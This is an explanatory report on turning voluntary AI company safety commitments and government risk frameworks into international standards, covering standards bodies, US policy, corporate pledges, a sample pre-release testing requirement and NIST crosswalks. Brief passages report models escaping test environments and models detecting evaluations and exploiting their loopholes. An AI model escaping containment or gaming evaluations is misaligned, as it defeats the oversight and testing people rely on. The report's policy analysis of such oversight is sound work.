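# Extending voluntary AI safety commitments and risk frameworks internationally through standards bodies

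## The instruments, the standards bodies and the original plan

International AI standards are documents in which experts and delegates from many countries agree how developers should describe, test and manage AI systems. Much of the safety content comes from public voluntary commitments by AI companies and voluntary risk management frameworks published by governments. Extending these internationally means persuading other governments to back them and getting standards bodies to turn them into agreed requirements, which national laws and trade rules can later make binding. The United States began this effort with an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but much of the standards work has continued.

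### One safety practice in six forms

One safety practice is to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Testers might check, for example, whether the model gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon.

The loosest form of the practice is a *voluntary commitment*, in which a company announces that it will run such tests on every new frontier model. The company usually decides for itself what counts as a test, and it mostly risks embarrassment if it skips one.

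A *risk management framework* is a structured set of steps for finding, measuring and reducing risks. The best-known one for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A company using a framework would list the ways people could misuse its model, choose a way to measure each risk, record the results and decide who may approve the release. The company still chooses the tests and the score that should stop a release. Frameworks need not be public. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a standards committee can do little with it.

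A *technical standard* is narrower than the everyday word suggests, because the definition that ISO and IEC use requires "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, open for public comment, on measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model. It is very close to the example, but it is guidance, not a standard, because it comes from a single agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, whose name NIST has lately written CAISSI. DualChem, a benchmark for judging model risk in chemistry, is not a standard either. The company Scale AI built it with the centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A real standard for pre-release testing might fix how testers choose tasks, how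 hard they try to draw out a capability, and what their report must contain, so that two laboratories on different continents could compare results.

*Conformity assessment* is any procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard, including testing, audit and certification. The developer can do it alone, or an outside certifier can, ideally one that is accredited, meaning formally recognised as competent. Conformity assessment is underdeveloped for AI. Safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

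A *regulation* is a binding rule that a public authority makes and enforces. It could forbid companies to release untested models and set fines for those that do. Legislators can write the test into the law or refer to a standard and leave the detail to engineers.

A *treaty* binds states. Governments would promise one another to require pre-release testing on their own territory, and most would then need a national law to impose that requirement. Treaties can also use standards. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the example of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, which refers to ISO product standards.

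### Who writes standards, and who decides

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works the same way for electrical and electronic technology, through national committees. In 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 now handles artificial intelligence. Experts, many of whom work for companies, draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Governments therefore have no seat of their own, although in some countries, including China, the national body is part of the state.

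The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Companies and universities can join its technical work, but governments make the final decision on recommendations that involve regulation or policy. The ITU's AI standards mostly concern telecommunications networks.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose best-known standards include Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Individual experts, and in some projects companies, write and vote on its standards. Cihon reported that anyone interested could join the working groups for its AI ethics series by contacting them. He still rated SC 42 the more useful venue because he found governments that had written ISO standards into regulation, but none that had done so with IEEE standards.

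CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, which vote on the standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards that the European Commission requested for the EU AI Act. Participation by Americans and other outsiders "is sometimes limited", according to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is easier to enter, because companies, public authorities and research organisations from inside and outside Europe can join it directly and vote. But when the Commission has requested the standard, national standards bodies make the decisions at ETSI too.

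NIST has no members and publishes its own guidance, so it is not a standards body in this sense. It also does measurement research, coordinates the federal government's positions on AI standards, and sends staff to SC 42, where they are among many American participants. One of NIST's stated aims is to get its AI Risk Management Framework into international standards. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, signs voluntary agreements with frontier developers for access to models before release and runs national-security tests on them, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides.

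Standards bodies have different formal rules about who decides, but their participants are more alike. When NIST consulted on its plan, some contributors noted that most participants came from industry and that large technology companies were the most active. Many reported that universities and civil society had taken little part, and numerous commenters said the same of low- and middle-income countries. Under any plan to spread safety rules worldwide, some countries may therefore have to adopt standards they did not help develop.

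### Cihon's argument

Peter Cihon wrote his 2019 report at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, before companies had made safety commitments like today's. He started from the concern that countries competing for AI investment would be lax about oversight. A new international agency might help, but existing standards bodies already had procedures for reaching agreement among experts and a record of getting their standards adopted.

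Cihon bases his argument on a distinction between network standards and enforced standards. Firms follow network standards without outside pressure because doing so benefits them. A phone maker, for example, adopts a common protocol because it wants its phones to connect to everyone else's. Enforced standards, such as pollution limits, ask a firm to bear a cost for the benefit of outsiders. Each firm gains by skipping the cost whatever its rivals do, even though all are worse off if everyone skips it, a structure known as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone outside the firm therefore has to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. Pre-release testing looks like a case for an enforced standard, because the developer pays for the tests and releases later, while most of the protection goes to other people.

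From there he makes three claims that bear on the international route.

Standards can build trust among rivals. A laboratory that publicly commits to a specific standard gives competitors some information about its practices without opening its research to them. Agreed definitions and measurements can also lay the groundwork for firmer agreements, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol. One of the two prototype standards Cihon proposed was a common way to assess what AI systems can do, which a later agreement could refer to. This is the most speculative part of his case, because it rests on analogies with ozone and nuclear test bans, and he had no example of AI rivals coming to trust each other through a standard.

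Cihon cites certification figures as evidence that standards spread good practice. In 2017 firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Firms will evidently pay for an enforced standard when regulators and customers notice the certificate. These figures don't measure how much firms change their conduct, and Cihon himself says that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

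Finally, standards can lead to binding rules. Governments cite them in regulations and purchasing contracts, multinationals require suppliers to meet them, and the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) requires members to base technical rules for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company under a strict rule at home may also campaign for the same rule abroad, as DuPont did with ozone-depleting chemicals so that its foreign competitors would face the same constraints.

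Cihon acknowledges that these pressures have limits. Nearly all of them work through buying and selling, so they weaken as the thing to standardise gets further from a sale. Nobody buys basic research, and he thought a safety standard for it, which would have no precedent, was unlikely to develop "without concerted effort from the AI community". Pre-release testing is a borderline case. A customer or a regulator can ask for a test report when a model goes on the market, but a model that a company trains and uses only internally has no customer to ask. Developer participation was also low when he wrote, with Google and Microsoft the only leading AI organisations taking part in the US committee that feeds into SC 42.

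### The American plan of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, combined voluntary commitments and standards in one foreign policy on AI. Section 11 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of State to encourage allies and partners to support voluntary commitments like those US companies had made, and to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to lead a coordinated effort with allies and standards bodies on "AI-related consensus standards". Commerce had 270 days to produce a plan for global engagement, which had to follow the principles of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It then had a further 180 days to report on what agencies had done under the plan.

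The result was NIST AI 100-5, which appeared on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. It covers only the technical half and does not explain how the substance of a company's voluntary commitment is supposed to reach a standards committee, which is the first step in the route.

What the plan does offer is an order of priorities. NIST sorted possible topics by how badly people needed a standard and how far the science had come:

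| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and privacy, incident response |
| Needed, but more scientific work or maturity required first | Energy use of models, conformity assessment, shared test datasets |
| Needed, but significant foundational work required | Interpretability and explainability, design of human-AI decision-making |

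Testing, which includes the example of dangerous-capability tests, is in the top row. But NIST thought that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might need further work before anyone could standardise it, as might the choice of test methods for safety risks. Conformity assessment had to wait until there were standards to certify against. SC 42 also had little to build on, since in June 2024 only 3 of its 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress were about measurement.

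Timing was the reason for caution, because AI moves so fast that a standard is likely to come too early or too late. A standard written ahead of the science may be useless or even harmful, and a late one describes technology that people have stopped using. In the meantime, the plan allowed crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework's elements to another's, but it favored international standards as more durable and more widely acceptable.

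The plan recommended research to support future standards, wider participation (with translation and training for poorer countries) and diplomacy in favour of open, consensus-based standards. American officials were to bring up standards in bilateral talks, including those held by the AI Safety Institute, and to agree shared principles with allies. It named lead agencies for these tasks but set no budgets or deadlines, and most of the work depended on private companies choosing to take part.

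The original plan was less than six months old when President Trump revoked the order that created it, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order and directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it. Commerce's report on the plan's progress had been due on 22 January.

The diplomatic instruction on voluntary commitments lapsed with the order. The technical programme continued, probably because NIST had worked on AI standards for years beforehand and did not need the order to keep going. In April 2025 the agency reissued the plan with "minor editorial updates" (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*). In March 2026 NIST was still presenting the same three levels of readiness. Its staff were contributing to SC 42 projects,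 including two documents on red-teaming and one on conformity assessment. It had also begun a pilot called Zero Drafts, in which NIST writes a first text with public input and then submits it to a standards body, hoping to save time. The pilot's first two subjects are testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

The purpose of US work on AI standards has changed more than the work itself. The 2023 order referred to promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the slides quote, directs officials to use international standards bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A red-teaming standard might be worded the same way under either document, but China has a vote in SC 42 and may be slower to support a text that Washington presents in the plan's terms.

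Section 11 dealt with the early part of the route from promise to obligation, and Cihon's mechanisms supply most of the rest. For pre-release testing the full chain would run as follows:

1. Promise: a company says publicly that it will test its models for dangerous capabilities before release.
2. Framework: a government or company sets out the steps for doing so.
3. Allied agreement: several governments endorse the same practice.
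4. Standard: a recognised body agrees how to run and report the tests.
5. Compliance check: an assessor confirms that a developer followed the standard.
6. National law: a legislature or regulator requires the tests and refers to the standard.
7. Global obligation: trade rules or a treaty commit states to the same requirement.

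## From a company's promise to a testable requirement

Since July 2023, AI companies have endorsed four prominent sets of safety promises or principles. Most of the wording describes good practice in general terms. A standards committee needs requirements that an assessor can check, so it would have to specify much that the companies left open.

### What companies have promised, and to whom

The first promises were eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitment closest to pre-release testing was to red-team models, using both staff and outsiders, for risks that included chemical, biological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. Others covered sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the learned numbers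 that make up a model) from theft, and publishing reports on what models can and can't do. The companies said they would keep to all eight until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these commitments remained in place when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen companies to join included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, which extended the promises well beyond North America and Europe. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The framework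 had to include thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This is the firmest promise in any of the four sets of commitments, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

The third set of promises followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both earlier sets of promises, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors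 its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They left open turning the measures into law later, but for now the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the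 pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the pact as a path towards a self-regulation standard but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed the following (xAI now appears under its parent company, SpaceX):

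| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

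A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditor has no deadline to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one, if any, are unknown.

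The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as still voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) goes further and calls voluntary commitments the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems. It compares six ways of governing AI and judges this one to have the weakest institutional design. Its test of accountability has three conditions: outsiders can observe what the company does, a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The accord, which came out after Rost's paper, meets the first condition only in part, because auditors will see inside the company but report to its own board. It does nothing to meet the other two conditions outside the company.

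The latest set, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the vaguest. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with them in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles as saying that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that people should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. It is hard to see how an assessor could fail a company on any of these.

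It isn't clear that the companies promised anything. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants, but LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of them signatories. The foundation also says it is not trying to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice, including by testing systems and being clear about who is accountable at each stage.

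### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They then searched each company's own publications, up to 31 December 2024, for evidence that it had done what each indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

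The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven companies on zero and none on full marks, it can't be higher than about 21%, so 17% must be the right figure. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Some single indicators were weaker still. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic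 showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On red-teaming, the promise closest to pre-release testing, only those same two of the 16 companies could show from their own documents that they had covered every risk area they had promised to cover.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it publishes. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a security team has good reasons not to disclose how it protects model weights. Other scores are too high. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. There is also no baseline, so nobody can tell how much the companies would have done without signing. Still, a standard depends on what outsiders can verify. Every company except Apple had had about 15 months or more to act on its promises,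 and 53% is a fair measure of the progress outsiders could verify.

The two researchers disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely because the wording of the commitments was ambiguous. One commitment, for example, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. The researchers decided that a company met it by naming such a team and documenting that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. A drafting committee would have to make similar decisions, and companies would argue over each one.

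### How companies have changed their own frameworks

The Seoul promise left much of the detail to the companies' own frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A company that writes its own framework can also loosen it. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

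Anthropic made the most disputed change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

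Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with *TIME*, arguing that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. On this view, if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. Critics think a company that warns of the danger should not be racing towards it. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

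The defence is coherent and close to Cihon's Prisoner's Dilemma, since a firm that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals gain. But the same reasoning applies to any unilateral promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, which is a problem for a route that starts from such promises. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had joined and which contain no exception for what competitors do. In practice, a company can avoid an open breach by moving its threshold, because it alone decides where the threshold lies.

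### One promise written as a requirement

A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities before release might become the requirement below, which an assessor could check. The capability in this example is helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The numbers are illustrative, except for the computing threshold, which Executive Order 14110 used for its reporting rule.

1. **Scope.** The requirement covers every general-purpose model that a developer trains with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and every later version that is more capable by a stated margin. Release means the first use by anyone outside the development team, including the company's other employees.
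2. **Test method.** The developer randomly assigns novices to two equal groups. Both attempt harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model, with its refusals switched off. Graders do not know who was in which group.
3. **Threshold.** The model passes if the developer can be 95% confident that it raises the success rate by less than 15 percentage points.
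4. **Record.** Before release the developer files a report giving the exact model version, the tasks, the number of participants, the results for both groups and any departure from the method.
5. **Assessor.** An independent organisation that had no part in building or testing the model checks the report against the raw data and signs it before release.

Scope is harder to define than it looks. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Testing before release is also too late for some risks. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems did so from evaluation environments, and a test just before release would not have prevented that. The accord handles this better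 because it covers training as well as deployment.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. A committee can't solve this problem by drafting the test method carefully. The clause above would need a further check, such as comparing the model's behaviour in the trial and in ordinary use, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do this. The developer must also decide how hard to try to draw the capability out, and a weak attempt will usually make the model look safer.

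The threshold needs more than a number. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 20 succeed without the model while 29 succeed with it. The model seems to add 9 percentage points, which is under the limit of 15. But small trials are noisy. If *p* is the success rate with the model, *q* the rate without it and *n* the number of people in each group, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is approximately

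(*p* − *q*) + 1.645 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]

For this trial the limit is about 19 points, above the 15-point threshold, so the model fails. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the limit falls to about 14 points and the model passes. A company that looked only at the observed difference would pass the model in both cases. Two companies that promised the same threshold could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

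Something like the first result has already happened. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. A full requirement would have to state whether added safeguards turn a fail into a pass, and how the developer must show that they work. The choice of 15 points is a judgement about how much added danger the public should bear, which statistics can't settle. Under the Seoul commitments, each company makes that judgement itself.

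Decisions about the record and the assessor are mostly about who can see which information. Some details of a biological test would help an attacker, so the developer might publish a summary and give the full report only to the assessor and the government. The accord's main contribution is the outside auditor, although the company hires the auditor. This auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is a different job from that of the assessor in clause 5. An auditor could honestly confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are lax.

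The promises supply the following parts. Whatever the table does not fix stays with the company.

| Part | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models stronger than the market's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
| Test method | Red-teaming in named risk areas | Company's choice | Company's choice |
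| Threshold | None | Required, but each company sets its own | None, though minimum internal standards are due in January 2027 |
| Record | Public reports, including on safety evaluations | A published framework, and public information with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | Reports to a board committee |
| Assessor | Outside red-teamers, with no power to pass or fail a model | Outside evaluators where appropriate | An external auditor of the controls |

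A committee that took the best cell from each row would have a usable scope, a duty to report and an outside auditor, but no common test or pass mark. The accord's signatories may fill some of these gaps at their regular meetings, or a planned industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, might do so.

### Whether to standardise promises this weak

A standard copied from today's promises could lock them in. A company that can show a certificate for meeting the minimum has less reason to do more, and companies that already do more might cut back towards the minimum. The accord would be a poor template on its own, because a company could have the team, the auditor and the board committee without any threshold for stopping a release. Test methods also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues list the growing difficulty of pre-release testing among the developments of a single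 year, so a method that a committee fixed in early 2025 might already miss dangerous models.

Without a common standard, it is hard to tell a weak promise from a strong one. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could compare 16 companies that had all signed the same commitments. They advise governments to state precisely the goal of each commitment, along with the evidence that would show completion. If every developer reported its results in the same form, a reader could see that one accepts an extra 5 percentage points of success and another accepts 20, even if people still disagreed about the right number.

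Freezing a strong promise in a standard can also protect it. Anthropic removed its pause commitment by issuing a new version of its own policy. If the commitment had been part of an international standard, the company could have stopped following it but could not have rewritten it, and customers and regulators would have noticed the departure more easily. But a committee that included Anthropic's competitors might never have agreed to the clause.

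The case for a common text seems strongest for scope and records, because even an imperfect shared definition lets outsiders compare companies. It seems weakest for test methods and pass marks. One reasonable compromise would be to standardise the definitions and the reporting format first, require each developer to state its own threshold in common units, and keep the test methods in a separate document that experts can revise more often. A company with a lax threshold would still comply if it reported the threshold honestly.

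## Matching one country's risk framework to another's

Government risk frameworks are usually longer and more orderly than companies' promises, but each country tends to write its own. Officials connect them with crosswalks, tables that match the contents of one framework to another, which NIST's 2024 plan allowed as a stopgap. NIST lists crosswalks with texts from Singapore, Japan and South Korea, each matched to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a supplement to it.

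### What the NIST framework contains

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It is voluntary, and NIST (2023) intended it for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its core has four functions. *Govern* covers the whole organisation's policies, culture and responsibilities. The others can apply to a particular system. *Map* means working out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing or otherwise analysing those risks, and *Manage* means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. A frontier developer should first settle, under Govern, who can stop a release. It might then list biological misuse under Map, run a trial with novices under Measure and make the release decision under Manage.

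The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to an unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. A typical subcategory, Govern 1.7, calls for "processes and procedures" for retiring AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. An assessor would struggle to fail anyone on this, because a company with a one-page shutdown procedure and a company with a tested plan for every system could both say that they have processes in place.

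In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It suggests more than 200 actions for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and numbers them by subcategory, so GV-1.7-001 is the first action under Govern 1.7. An unofficial summary lists 12 risks, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This part of the profile is the closest to the dangerous-capability tests that frontier developers have promised.

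NIST is now revising the framework. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST said in August 2026 that the new version was still in progress, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Other work has continued with the old version. In April 2026, for example, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a profile for AI in critical infrastructure.

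These deletions would affect matching, though they have little to do with testing frontier models. The heading and first subcategory of Govern 3 are about workforce diversity, and the profile's 12 risks include environmental impacts and information integrity. Japan's guidelines have provisions on disinformation and on diversity and inclusion. If NIST deletes its text on these topics, those provisions will have no American counterpart.

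### How officials and companies make a crosswalk

The first step is to choose the unit of comparison. INCITS/AI, the US committee that feeds into SC 42, compared the NIST framework's four functions with ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. In 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) matched the framework's 19 categories to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit. Microsoft compared the more detailed subcategories with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association started from the 67 items in its own guidebook, and NIST (2024) lists the subcategories that correspond to each item.

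Broad categories are easy to match, but the matches are not very informative. Under NIST's Measure 2 category, organisations evaluate AI systems for trustworthy characteristics. The crosswalk with Singapore (NIST, 2023) matches this category to items under all 11 of AI Verify's principles, from transparency to environmental well-being. A company could hardly use that row to find out which test it still had to run.

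Next, somebody who knows each text looks for the corresponding passages. For the crosswalk with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, NIST supplied 39 topics and their subcategories, and Japan identified the matching sections of its own guidelines. Matches are rarely one to one. In the May 2025 crosswalk for the generative AI profile, NIST (2025) matches one AI Verify item, Accountability 9.1.1, to 13 American actions, so either the item is very broad or some of the matches are loose.

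A crosswalk then needs a way to mark partial matches. INCITS/AI noted whether all the sub-clauses under an ISO heading correspond or only specific ones. The Japanese crosswalk has a column for written comments. Neither crosswalk with Singapore marks partial matches, so a close match and a distant one look the same.

Finally, whoever matches two frameworks should record what each one lacks. NIST notes that clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 23894, on communication and consultation, has no match in NIST's own framework, but it does not list what the ISO text lacks. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, a separate table of US and Japanese terms, does this better, noting that the Japanese guidelines do not define validation, privacy or explainability, and that the NIST framework does not define "human-centric" or "fair competition".

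| Text matched to NIST's | Date | American unit | Partial matches | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | October 2023 | 19 categories | Not marked | None recorded |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | September 2024 | 39 topics | Written comments | Missing definitions, in a separate table |
| AI Verify, for generative AI | May 2025 | More than 200 actions | Not marked | None recorded |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised) | August 2025 | 4 functions | "All" or "specific" sub-clauses | One ISO clause |

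### One row from the Japanese crosswalk

The decommissioning row in NIST's *Crosswalk 2* is a partial match. It pairs Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 from the American framework with U-7.i and U-7.ii, two items from a Japanese appendix for businesses that use AI. According to the comment, the American text emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting systems down safely, while the Japanese text focuses on the information that stakeholders should receive after use of a system ends.

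The Japanese items and Govern 1.7 both address the end of a system's life, but a company can follow either one without following the other. If a bank in Tokyo stops using a model that screens loan applications and tells its customers and business partners what they need to know, it has done what the Japanese items mainly call for. It could still fall short of Govern 1.7, because it may have no plan for other software that relied on the model's scores. An American bank could have an excellent shutdown plan and still not inform its customers or partners.

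The other crosswalks match Govern 1.7 differently. Microsoft matched it to the ISO/IEC 42001 section on operating and monitoring an AI system, though that section's title doesn't mention retiring one. The 2025 crosswalk with Singapore matches the profile's first action under Govern 1.7 to Accountability 9.4.1, without comment. Only the Japanese crosswalk indicates how close the match is.

Even there, most rows are less helpful. For 33 of the 39 topics the comment is "No differences noted", though according to a footnote this does not mean there are none. One of these rows covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and includes 21 American subcategories. Yet according to the table of terms, NIST defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. The Japanese guidelines do not define it and instead call for systems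 to be verifiable where necessary and technically possible. A Japanese company following them could reasonably do much less than NIST's definition describes.

The row on adversarial attacks is closer to pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities. It shows that both governments warn of such attacks, but that NIST also recommends red-teaming. Someone who wanted a common rule on red-teaming could therefore see from this row that the Japanese side needed new text.

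### Similar wording, equivalent requirements and legal acceptance

Governments tend to describe a finished crosswalk generously. IMDA announced that AI Verify and the NIST framework "are aligned". *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), credited the crosswalk with making the two countries' frameworks interoperable. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, described it as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. NIST is more careful, warning on its list of crosswalks, *Crosswalk Documents*, that a listing does not imply that either text fully covers the other.

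Calling two countries' risk frameworks "aligned" can mean three different things. They have *similar wording* if they address the same subject in much the same terms. They set *equivalent requirements* if everyone who meets one also meets the other. *Legal acceptance* means a government must accept evidence produced under the other country's rules as sufficient under its own.

Two countries could both require the novice trial for biological weapons before release, with identical clauses except that the first allows the model to raise the success rate by up to 5 percentage points and the second by up to 15. A developer whose trial can rule out an increase above 12 points, but not a smaller one, could release the model only in the second country, so the requirements are not equivalent despite their similar wording. If both countries chose 15 points and the same test method, the requirements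 would be equivalent, but the second country's regulator could still insist on a new trial in its own laboratory. To prevent that, the governments would need a law or an agreement on mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results or certificates.

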